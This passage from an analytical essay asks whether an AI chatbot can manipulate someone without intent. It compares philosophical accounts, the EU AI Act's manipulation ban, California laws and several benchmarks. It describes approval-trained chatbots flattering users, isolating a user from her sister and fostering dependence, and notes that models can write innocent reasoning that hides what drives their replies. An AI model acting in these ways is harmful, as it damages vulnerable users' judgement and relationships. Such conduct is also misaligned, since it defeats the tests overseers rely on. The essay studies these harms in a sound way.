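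This makes it possible to speak of a purpose that nobody has in mind. Mimicry in biology is a familiar example. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female bees, and a male that tries to mate with one carries off its pollen. Orchids don't intend to fool bees, but those that fooled more bees left more offspring, which is why the flowers now look and smell as they do. Biologists say that the function of the resemblance is to attract males, meaning roughly that this effect explains why the resemblance is there. A pebble might also happen to look like a bee, and a male might land on it, but attracting him would not be the function of the pebble's shape because it would not explain that shape.

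Klenk applies the same idea to technology. In his post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), he says that YouTube's recommendations are not accidental, because the system optimises for keeping people engaged, and that we can say this without attributing an intention to it. Training on approval resembles natural selection in that a model produces varied replies and the kinds that score well become more common. If flattery scores well because people like it, then its effect on people helps explain why the chatbot flatters Ruth. This holds even though Ruth did not rate those earlier replies, just as the bee that visits an orchid today is not one of the bees that the orchid's ancestors fooled.

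However, the explanatory condition has to be applied to each effect separately. If the developers trained Ruth's chatbot on single replies, her isolation is only a by-product, so the chatbot may meet the condition for winning her approval but not for isolating her. If they trained it on whole conversations, isolating people can be part of what earned the reward. The same messages could therefore manipulate Ruth into cutting off her sister in the second case but merely cause her to do so in the first, and we couldn't tell which had happened from the messages alone.

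It is also unclear what it means to bypass someone's reasoning. Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who reasons without error, yet a sycophantic chatbot can delude her even by telling her facts. This looks like manipulation, and if it is, manipulation can use a person's reasoning as well as bypass it.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account deals with this more easily. He asks why the influencer uses one method and not another. In his 2021 version, someone manipulates Ruth if they aim to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Klenk gives the example of a politician who doesn't care at all about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. None of the voters has reasoned badly, but if slogans had worked better,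 she would have used them instead.

This suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not shown the target any reasons. A teacher who wants her pupils to understand a proof would drop an explanation that didn't help them see why the proof works, while the politician would keep anything that won votes. Klenk compares manipulation with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid telling it.

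The 2021 version still requires an aim in the ordinary sense, but Klenk later dropped this requirement. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that has a particular goal and whose means are not chosen in order to reveal reasons. The goal can be a function. A "roach motel", for example, is a web design that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. Its function is to keep customers subscribed, whatever any particular designer had in mind. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to hold people's attention, and if an extremist video will do that, the feature can recommend it regardless of whether it gives them any reason to watch.

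Put this way, Klenk's account is close to Baron's. Both combine a goal regarding the target with a lack of concern for her as an agent (Baron) or a lack of interest in showing her reasons (Klenk). The main difference is that Baron's account requires someone who has the goal, while Klenk's does not.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk treated manipulative chatbots as mostly a future danger, arguing that programs like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output towards any goal except predicting text. That was doubtful even when he wrote it, because the same article describes how developers adjust language models to human rankings, and Chai had already published its method for choosing replies that keep people writing.

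### Five cases

The accounts differ most clearly when applied to the same cases, including the mud, Pollak's imagined guru who builds a model to separate followers from their families, and the approval-trained chatbot that turned Ruth against her sister.

The fourth comes from Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), also by Klenk. Designers often test two versions of a web page on random visitors to see which sells more, and software can run the test and publish the winner automatically. Suppose a designer who just wants a good page turns on this software. The winning version falsely warns every visitor that only two rooms are left, and the designer never looks at it.

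In the last case, a software fault pastes a line from someone else's conversation into Ruth's. She reads that her sister has been lying to her for years, believes it, and stops answering her sister's calls. The fault is random and has nothing to do with how people react to such lines.

| Case | Intent-based | Effects-based | Explanatory condition | Indifference view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud on the path | No | Yes, unless only people can manipulate | No: its effect does not explain the mud | No: the mud has no goal or function |
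| Web page chosen by automated testing | Noggle: no. Baron: yes, if the designer cared too little | Yes, if it misleads visitors | Yes: the page won because it misled them | Yes |
| Approval-trained chatbot | Only if the model plans, or someone at the company had the required aim | Yes, for users whose judgement it impairs | Yes for effects that raised its ratings, if it bypassed users' reasoning | Yes, if approval and not accuracy explains its replies |
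| Chatbot with a random error | No | Yes | No | No: the line serves no purpose |
| Guru's purpose-built model | Yes | Yes, if it works | Yes, if such messages tend to work | Yes |

Only the effects-based account counts the mud and the random error as manipulation. Someone who cared only about protecting Ruth might prefer it for that reason, since the stray line harmed her as much as the chatbot's flattery did. But "manipulation" would then mean no more than "harm to her judgement".

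Klenk presents the web page as a problem for theories that depend on intention. It is a problem for Noggle's, because the designer never tried to make anyone believe a falsehood. It is much less of a problem for Baron's, because the designer presumably wanted visitors to book and let a program choose the means without checking its choice, which looks like too little concern for the visitors. He would fall outside Baron's account only if he had no aim regarding visitors or had taken reasonable care over them.

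Under the explanatory condition, an error can also become manipulation later. Suppose the company discovers that people who receive the stray line about a lying relative use the chatbot for twice as long, and it decides not to fix the fault. Users see the same text as before, but the line's effect on them is now part of the reason it is still there. An intent-based account gives much the same result in this case, because somebody has now made a decision. The two accounts give different results if nobody discovers the fault and an automated test comparing versions of the chatbot keeps the faulty one because people use it more.

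### The case for requiring an intention

Defenders of intent can point out that most of the supposed counterexamples involve people who want something. The owner of the web page wants bookings, and the people who run Instagram want users to watch. If Baron is right that a manipulator needs only an aim to get people to do something and too little concern for them, these people may qualify, and we don't need to attribute purposes to software. On Baron's view, a company also couldn't defend itself by saying that it never meant to deceive anyone.

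They can add that an accusation of manipulation is a complaint against someone. If Ruth learns that Tom hid her messages, she has a grievance that she wouldn't have if the phone company had lost them, even though she would have missed the same parties. Tom treated her decision as an obstacle, whereas a program that repeats what scored well in training hasn't treated her as anything. On this view, the chatbot manipulates Ruth only figuratively, as the orchid "deceives" the bee. Even when people talk about manipulating a currency or a violin, examples Barnhill mentions in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, they seem to mean that somebody is doing it.

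This is a strong reply, but the careful company is a problem for it. Its engineers tested the chatbot for months with people like Ruth and found nothing, so they showed enough concern. Baron's account would then class what happened to Ruth as an accident, like the mud and the random error. But it differs from both in how it could be prevented. The software fault could have produced any line, and repairing it would solve the problem. The chatbot tells lonely people that only it understands them because they respond well to replies of that kind. If the company deletes that sentence but leaves the training as it is, another sentence with the same effect will probably take its place.

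Manne's view that people can manipulate from unconscious motives makes it harder to exclude the chatbot. Suppose a waiter habitually touches customers lightly on the shoulder when he brings the bill. Customers he touches tip more, and over the years the tips have reinforced the habit, though he has never noticed the connection. If his habit reveals an unconscious motive, we need a reason to deny that the chatbot's habit, which also persists because it is rewarded, reveals one too. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can answer that the waiter wants money while the chatbot may want nothing, but it isn't obvious that this difference matters to the customer.

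Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate what the influencer does from what happens to the person influenced. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that a machine with no intentions can manipulate someone. In Shakespeare's play, Iago leads Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Klenk says that if Iago turned out to be a machine, whatever was wrong with Othello's belief would still be wrong. If the belief had come from a bad dream instead, it would be tragic but not manipulated. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way.

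That would allow Ruth to say that she has been manipulated even if nobody manipulated her. But it replaces the question about intention with one about injustice, which is at least as hard to answer when the company took every reasonable precaution. Those who think manipulation requires intent would say that only an agent can do Ruth an injustice. Klenk thinks technology can enable an injustice without being an agent, but someone still has to say what Ruth was entitled to from a chatbot and did not get.

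Pepp and colleagues are willing to call the program itself the manipulator, but they do not conclude that we should blame it. They think companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing such programs, whatever their engineers intended. They seem right to separate manipulation from blame. The defenders of intent have a good argument about whom Ruth can resent, but it doesn't show that she wasn't manipulated.

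### Honest praise

An account that requires no intention may still classify too much as manipulation. Suppose Ruth writes a good poem and her chatbot accurately tells her that it is good. One reason the chatbot gives praise is that people like hearing it and rate it highly. The effect of praise on people therefore helps explain why the chatbot praised Ruth's poem, so the case meets the explanatory condition.

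Pepp and colleagues can reply that, on their account, the praise also has to bypass Ruth's reasoning. Accurate praise from a good judge of poetry gives her a reason to think well of her poem. It would be different if the praise left her unable to listen to anyone who criticised her work.

The indifference view counts more of the chatbot's praise as manipulative. If the chatbot would have praised a bad poem just as warmly, then the fact that its praise shows Ruth the merits of her poem does not explain why it gave that praise, and on Klenk's account even accurate praise is manipulative. This has some plausibility, because Ruth learns nothing about her poem from a judge who likes everything. But the view also covers much ordinary behavior. Klenk accepts that it makes manipulators of many people who sell things, and of parents who want a small child to put her coat on and don't much mind how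 they get her to do it. He replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That is consistent, but it makes a finding of manipulation less serious. If a father is manipulating his daughter when he gets her to put her coat on, then showing that a chatbot manipulates Ruth does little to show that it controls her.

Klenk also sees a risk that his view makes every generative AI system manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling good systems from bad ones. The risk is smaller for a chatbot whose developers also reward it for being correct, because showing people good reasons can then be a function of its replies in the same sense that pleasing them is.

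Smart clothes are a harder case for the explanatory condition than honest praise. Klenk mentions Noggle's example of someone who dresses up for a job interview, which is not rational persuasion or coercion and doesn't seem to be manipulation either. The candidate wears a suit because suits impress interviewers, perhaps without the interviewers thinking about it. If that is enough to bypass someone's reasoning, many job candidates are manipulators. Pepp and colleagues could answer that a suit is some evidence that the candidate takes the job seriously, so an interviewer who is only slightly impressed has not made a mistake. Then whether wearing the suit is manipulative depends on how impressed the interviewer ought to be, which the explanatory condition does not determine.

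Researchers could at least measure how much a chatbot's praise depends on the quality of the work. They could give it poems that independent readers had ranked, keep the supposed author's apparent pride constant, and check whether higher-ranked poems got more praise. Then they could use the same poem each time and change only how much the author seemed to want a compliment. Klenk similarly proposes comparing what a system says with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons.

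Companies reward several things at once, so the result is probably a mixture. OpenAI, for instance, rewards both correct answers and answers that users like. Pepp and colleagues require only that the influence partly explain the behaviour, and in a chatbot trained on ratings, approval probably explains a little of almost everything it writes. They could require a larger share, but they would have to say how large, and a company could then train its chatbot to stay just below that threshold. Or they could accept a small share and rely on the other half of their account, which would distinguish the compliment on Ruth's poem from the remark about her sister by how badly each damages her judgement.

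## Do AI laws and tests go by aim or by effect?

A regulator would need the records of the chatbot's training to find out how far approval explains a remark that turned Ruth against her sister, and might still not know. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act offers a way to avoid this problem, because it bans certain manipulative AI systems if they have either the aim or the effect of distorting people's behaviour.

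The first draft of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, would have banned systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to cover systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and to add manipulative and deceptive techniques.

### The European ban, phrase by phrase

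The ban in the final text applies only if all four of its conditions hold. Someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. These must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they otherwise would not have made. Finally, this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

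In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission does not read the word "purposefully" as exempting a chatbot just because nobody meant it to manipulate people, though the word seems to do so. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). But they are the best evidence so far of how regulators will apply it.

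*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* defines a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or "objectively" aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The aim can therefore be the technique's rather than any person's, and the ban extends to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission says a system may pick up manipulative techniques from training data that contains many examples of them, or may learn them because they raise its score in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main kind of approval training.

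An exception covers manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental", which could mean that the behaviour is rare or that its effect on people does not explain why it occurs. The second reading would bring the ban close to the explanatory condition. On that reading, flattery that training rewarded because people liked it is not incidental, however mild it is, but a stray line from a software fault is. Ruth's isolation would also be incidental if her chatbot learned only to please her one reply at a time, and the case would then depend on the company's precautions.

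The Act's explanation of intention is less clear. One of its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, states that the company need not intend to cause significant harm. It also warns against presuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion results from outside factors that the company couldn't foresee or control. That warning would hardly be necessary if effects were enough, so it may be left over from the earlier draft. The Commission treats it as a point about causation, so a company that tested its system properly is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in his own life.

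The Commission interprets "the objective, or the effect" to mean that an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary to meet this condition. It adds that the objective can belong to the system itself, which may pursue it implicitly even if nobody programmed it to. The planner, the imagined chatbot that predicts Ruth's behaviour and chooses replies to make her rely on it, would therefore meet the condition through its objective, while the habitual chatbot could meet it only through its effect. The Commission's example of effect without intention is a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. It exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise to excess without rest or water. The ban applies if one could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and come to serious harm, and the company has not taken appropriate measures.

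"Material distortion" excludes minor influences. The Commission borrows its test from consumer law and asks how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches. Ruth's case could fail that test, because the average user does not cut off her sister over a chatbot's remarks. But where a system adapts to each person, the authorities may consider the effect on the individual instead. The distortion must also lead to a decision. Ruth's refusal to answer her sister's calls meets this requirement. The ban does not seem to cover a man who comes to believe that he has discovered a new physics but does nothing about it.

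The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, its duration, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. It says psychological harm may accumulate slowly and stay hidden for a long time. One of its examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and may lead some towards suicide. Ruth's loss would be harder to judge. A quarrel that lasts a month is probably not significant harm, but a permanent break with her only close relative may be. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret all these bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the highest fines.

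Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also covers both objectives and effects, and it does not require that a person's ability to make informed decisions be impaired. The Commission takes exploiting a vulnerability to mean "objectively" making use of it in a harmful way. Paragraph (b) would help a 15-year-old whose chatbot had cut him off from his parents. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may feel it, so a lonely adult would not be covered, although paragraph (a) may still protect her.

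So the ban probably covers an approval-trained chatbot that nobody intended to be manipulative, if it learned to manipulate because manipulation scored well and if serious harm was likely. But the Commission looks beyond effects when it explains "reasonably likely" harm. It also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it, which is much like constructive knowledge. The careful company, which tested its chatbot for months on people like Ruth and found nothing, would have a good chance of escaping the ban.

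### California's two approaches

California's consumer privacy law uses the same idea for a narrower purpose. It defines a "dark pattern" as an interface designed or manipulated "with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. Under the state's regulations, the company's intent is a factor but is not decisive. A company that designed its interface innocently may still be responsible if it learns of this effect and does not fix it, and deliberate ignorance of the effect also counts against it.

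This deals well with the web page that wins an automated test because it misleads visitors, since the designer can't defend himself by saying that he never looked. But the rules concern people's choices about their personal data. If a companion chatbot pleaded with Ruth not to delete her chat history, someone might argue that the plea was part of the interface and so fell under the rules, but the chatbot's opinion of her sister has nothing to do with her data.

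California took a different approach to companion chatbots, requiring specific safeguards. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. An operator must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill that operators take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back.

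To enforce these duties, a court can check whether the operator had a procedure for suicidal users and followed it. Nobody has to prove that a chatbot manipulated anyone or what its maker wanted. This makes the law simpler to enforce, but it covers only the dangers legislators listed. Ruth is an adult, knows she is talking to a program and has never mentioned suicide, so a chatbot could talk her out of every friendship she has without breaching any of the duties described here.

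### Counting techniques and counting changed minds

Researchers who test AI models face the same choice between aim and effect as legislators, and most recent tests leave the question of intent open. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured separately how often the model used manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

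In the financial studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that favoured one fund. Everyone then divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small bonus on the result. Other studies did the same with public policies and food supplements. The model always had a hidden instruction to push people towards one option. The researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques in one version, and not to deceive anyone or invent facts in the other.

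They looked for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. They counted techniques this way only in the policy studies, where at least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other. Both versions changed more opinions about policy than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how many they changed.

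The results in the other fields were mixed. In finance, the version told to manipulate did better at strengthening opinions that people already held, but not at reversing them. In health, it reversed more opinions than the cards or the version not told to manipulate, which was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's views, while disparaging others correlated with more. The guilt may not have reduced the change, because the model may have used it when someone was already resisting.

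A model can score as manipulative on the count of techniques even if its clumsy pleading persuades nobody. The count of changed minds includes people whom the model persuaded with a good argument, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge by calling this measure "persuasive efficacy". Their definition of manipulation refers to "deliberately" subverting people's reasoning, but neither measure tests whether anything was deliberate. The researchers didn't need to test this because they gave the model its goal. The experiment therefore can't show how often a chatbot without such a goal would manipulate its users.

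Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, treat manipulation as a property of what a model does and say they make no claims about models' intentions. They tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six kinds of task. In one task, the model sells a product whose defects it knows about, and a scripted buyer asks five factual questions. The score is the share of answers that are false or misleading. In another, the model sorts a product manager's 20 emails after reading a hidden hint that messages on a certain topic count against its performance. The score is how much more often it buries important messages on that topic than important ones on other topics.

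The email task shows how a test can deal with purpose without looking for an intention. A careless model would bury messages on the unwelcome topic as often as the other messages. If the model mainly buries those on the unwelcome topic, something about that topic explains its behaviour, whether or not the model planned anything. A researcher could similarly compare how a chatbot answers users who rely on it and users who do not.

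The models' rankings hardly agreed from one task to another. Zaman and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.055 between the rankings on the first five tasks, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative as a seller. With only six models, a single pair of rankings can easily agree or disagree by chance. Some of the scores are also doubtful measures of manipulation. In one game, a model counts as exploiting the others if it contributes little to a common fund, which is selfish but need not mislead anyone. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that sells honestly will also treat a lonely user well.

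*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) presents another benchmark, which takes some of its labels for model output directly from research on coercive control. These labels are isolation, secrecy, surveillance, restriction of autonomy and dependency. Half of the 110 prompts come from would-be manipulators, who ask for help keeping someone "emotionally hooked", for instance. The other half come from possible victims, such as a woman who asks what to do about a person who seems to be isolating her. The model should refuse the first group and help the second.

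The benchmark therefore tests whether an AI agent would help Tom control Ruth, not whether it would control her itself. The human user supplies the intent, so the test doesn't depend on whether the AI has any. Tan and colleagues also built a filter that blocks risky replies, and compared it with a general instruction to be safe. The filter raised the rate of refusals to manipulators by 33.6 percentage points and the rate of protective answers to victims by 39.1, and their AI judge found no remaining cases of harmful help. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge's scores also decided which replies the filter blocked.

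*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, includes aims in its definition of manipulation, which is covert influence towards "the manipulator's predefined goals". The researchers had 13 models talk to a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios and write down their thoughts before every reply. An AI judge read the thoughts and replies and scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10, using the thoughts as evidence of hidden intentions. This could reveal a plan before it worked on anyone. But, as in the Williams experiment, the written thoughts may not be what produced the replies. A developer could also improve a model's score by training it to write innocent thoughts, without changing how it treats people.

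Yue and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (about −0.89) between a model's total manipulation score and how well the user resisted. This suggests that manipulative techniques work, which the DeepMind experiment did not consistently find. Where the two studies differ, the DeepMind experiment deserves more weight because it had human participants. In the study by Yue and colleagues, a language model played the user, and the analysis relied on an AI judge's scores. A judge that had just rated a conversation highly manipulative may also have been more likely to conclude that the user gave in. The correlation was also calculated from 65 averages rather than individual conversations, which hides much of the variation.

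| Test | Where the aim comes from | What the researchers measure | Who is on the receiving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | A hidden instruction to the model | Techniques, and changes in belief and behaviour | 10,101 people |
| Zaman and colleagues | Roles, incentives and hints that vary by task | Conduct such as false answers, and sometimes its effects | Other models and scripted characters |
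| Tan and colleagues | The human user in the prompt | Whether the model helps a manipulator or protects a victim | Nobody: the third person is imaginary |
| Yue and colleagues | A hidden objective, with the model's written thoughts as evidence | Strategies, and how well the user resists | A simulated user |

None of these tests covers what happened to Ruth, whose chatbot gradually cut her off from other people over hundreds of messages without being told to. *CogManip* comes closest because one of its strategies is encouraging dependence, but its conversations last four turns. Akbulut and colleagues left contexts such as companionship and romance for later work.

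### What real conversations show

Studies of real conversations avoid the problem of supplied goals. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They used an automated classifier to look for conversations in which Claude could disempower the user by confirming a false belief, making a moral judgement on their behalf, or steering them into an action that did not fit their values.

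Severe cases were rare. The classifier found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300 (over 1,100 conversations in this sample), of distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70. However, the classifier rated each conversation's potential to disempower someone, which is a judgement about its likely effect, and Anthropic could seldom see what the person did next.

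Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. When the conversation also contained signs that someone had acted on Claude's judgement or advice, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it, the ratings fell below the usual level. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations highly. Unlike someone who regrets a message, a person who has accepted a delusion doesn't know that anything went wrong and thinks the chatbot helped him to see the truth.

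This makes it hard to measure harm by asking users, and it is a bigger problem for a company that trains on their answers. Ruth might give her chatbot a thumbs-up the same evening she decides never to ring her sister again.

In a smaller study of people who use chatbots as companions, *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, after setting aside those that were only role play. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2 per cent of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5 per cent. The coders counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so if a user told the chatbot they were miserable because of a divorce, the coders treated that as background.

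This rule is stricter than most, but it still has limits. The coders could see only what people told their chatbots, so they would miss users who had drifted away from their friends without noticing, and might miss those who were too ashamed to mention it. Of the 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their private conversations, and those with the most painful histories may have been the least willing. On the other hand, most of the recorded harms were passing emotions such as anger or sadness, so 10.5 per cent is not the rate of serious, lasting harm.

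### Did the chatbot cause it?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused any of these cases. In any population that large, many people are psychotic or manic in a given week, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. If the rate in the general population were one in a thousand, 800 million people would include 800,000 cases without any chatbot.

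Errors in detection matter too, because the condition is rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. The method might also miss people who hide their symptoms, so the true number could be higher.

Causation requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Imagine that researchers could give a chatbot to 100,000 people chosen at random and withhold it from another 100,000. After a year, 70 people in the first group have developed delusions, against 50 in the second. If the groups were otherwise alike and the difference is not down to luck, the chatbot added 20 cases:

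70 − 50 = 20

If the chatbot never prevented a case, it caused 20 of the 70, or about 29 per cent, but nobody could tell which 20. If each of the 70 people had to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused his illness, all of them would fail on these figures alone, although the company had certainly harmed some of them. Each would need evidence about his own case, such as a log in which the delusion starts with something the chatbot said. If the chatbot also prevented ten cases by comforting lonely people, it must have caused 30 to leave the same difference of 20. An average effect can therefore hide serious harm to some users when others benefit.

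An experiment like this would be unethical if the researchers expected anyone to become psychotic. Companies often release a new version to some users before others, which gives them a less troubling source of evidence. In the weeks between the two releases, OpenAI could compare how often signs of delusion appear in each group. It would have to check that the new version had not merely made people more willing to talk about their delusions.

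Causation is a bigger problem for some legal tests than for others. If a law requires actual harm, a claimant must prove the causal link in his own case. The AI Act requires only a plausible link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely. A regulator could therefore rely on the imagined experiment and act on the 20 extra cases without identifying them. Scottish domestic-abuse law also uses tests of likely harm, but such a test is easier to justify in the AI Act, because a mistake usually means that a company has to change its product or pay a fine, rather than that someone goes to prison.

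### Influence that people want

Judging by effects also seems to condemn influence that people have asked for. Suppose Ruth keeps texting a man who treated her badly, and tells her chatbot to talk her out of it every evening. It nags her, reminds her of the worst things he said, and appeals to her pride. After a month she has lost touch with him. The chatbot has used her emotions to cut her off from someone, but she wanted it to.

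The European Commission would probably allow this nagging because Ruth knew about it and freely chose it. It gives the example of a language-learning app that tells users it uses subliminal techniques. Agreeing in advance to a particular kind of pressure is different from being grateful for it afterwards. Ruth also agreed to use the chatbot that turned her against her sister, but she did not agree to be influenced in that way. Even advance agreement should count only while she can withdraw it. If she told the chatbot to stop nagging and it continued because nagging made her use it more, her original request would no longer excuse it.

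Anthropic's researchers found that users often took an active part in giving up their own judgement. They asked Claude what to do, treated it as an authority and followed its advice with little question. A defender of chatbots could say that people have always done this with priests, doctors and older sisters. The fairest way to judge a chatbot is by how it uses that authority. When Ruth asks what to text, it can set out the considerations on each side and leave the decision to her, or it can tell her what to text, and only then is she likely to still be asking in a year.

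Comfort is harder to judge, because it can look like control from the outside. Suppose Ruth is still living with Tom. Her chatbot tells her that she doesn't owe him an account of her evenings, that she deserves better, and that she could stay with her sister for a while. She leaves him. A test that counted lost relationships, or phrases such as "you deserve better", would treat this chatbot like the one that turned her against her friends. But this time she is free to see anyone she likes, and the chatbot has directed her to her sister, who can disagree with it.

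The study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how easily a measure can miss this difference. One of its 14 signs of overreliance is that the user feels less alone, which for many people is the reason to have a companion. The most common sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations that had any sign. One user counted under this sign had asked the chatbot for stories about its life as a spy. Only five of the conversations contained a statement that the user did not need to talk to anyone else. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single sign proves dependence or harm, but a company that suppressed all 14 would remove much harmless comfort.

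### What a search for aims leaves out

Judging by aims avoids some of these serious difficulties. A hidden plan to isolate Ruth would be objectionable before it had any effect, and nobody would have to prove that it caused her loneliness. Judging by aims would also distinguish the chatbot that helped her leave Tom from the guru's model that tells her to leave her family.

People who look for an aim tend to find none in the cases that prompted the question, because approval training can produce a controlling pattern that doesn't appear in any instruction or memo. A similar problem arises in the DeepMind experiment, where researchers told one version of the model to manipulate people and told the other not to deceive them. Someone who judged by the instructions would worry only about the first version, but the second still used manipulative techniques in nearly one in eleven of its policy replies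 and changed about as many opinions as the first.

If a company is liable only for what it intended, its safest course is to train its models on user approval, measure their effects as little as possible and write nothing down. California's rule on deliberate ignorance and the Commission's questions about preventive measures both remove the advantage of not knowing.

### A pattern of conduct and its likely effect

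A better test would be whether the chatbot's conduct over time forms a pattern likely to take away a person's ability to hear from others, disagree or leave. The test requires a pattern because single replies are usually innocent. Anyone might tell Ruth that she can skip a party. If a chatbot says something similar whenever she mentions another person, for 300 messages, it is doing what Tom did. The test uses the likely effect so that nobody has to wait for Ruth to lose her relationship with her sister, or prove afterwards that it would otherwise have lasted.

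A company could run such a test before release. It would write several hundred long conversations in which users mention friends, relatives and partners, some kind and some abusive. It would count how often the chatbot encouraged contact, discouraged it or presented itself as a substitute, and check whether it treated kind people and abusive ones differently. It would then run the same conversations with a user who has begun to rely on the chatbot. If the chatbot disparages a kind sister more to that user, though the sister is the same, the user's reliance helps to explain the difference.

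Conduct may be a bad guide to effects. In the DeepMind experiment, more manipulation did not reliably change more minds, so a pattern that looks controlling may have no effect, which is a reason to measure both conduct and effects. Researchers can't ethically try to break up families, but they could test on a smaller scale whether people who have discussed a minor quarrel with the chatbot are less willing to call the other person than people who wrote about it in a diary. A pattern that had no effect in repeated studies of this kind would be a fault of style, but if it reliably discouraged people from calling, that would be evidence of likely harm to people who have such conversations every night.

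Someone still has to decide how likely and how serious the effect must be, and whose reactions to consider. An average over all users can miss harm to a small vulnerable group like the one in the Williams experiment, so the company has to test with people like Ruth in mind, though it will not think of everyone. The careful company did all this and found nothing before release. But if it leaves the chatbot unchanged after complaints arrive from people who have stopped speaking to their relatives, the harm is now foreseeable, and a regulator can establish this without knowing what anyone at the company wanted.
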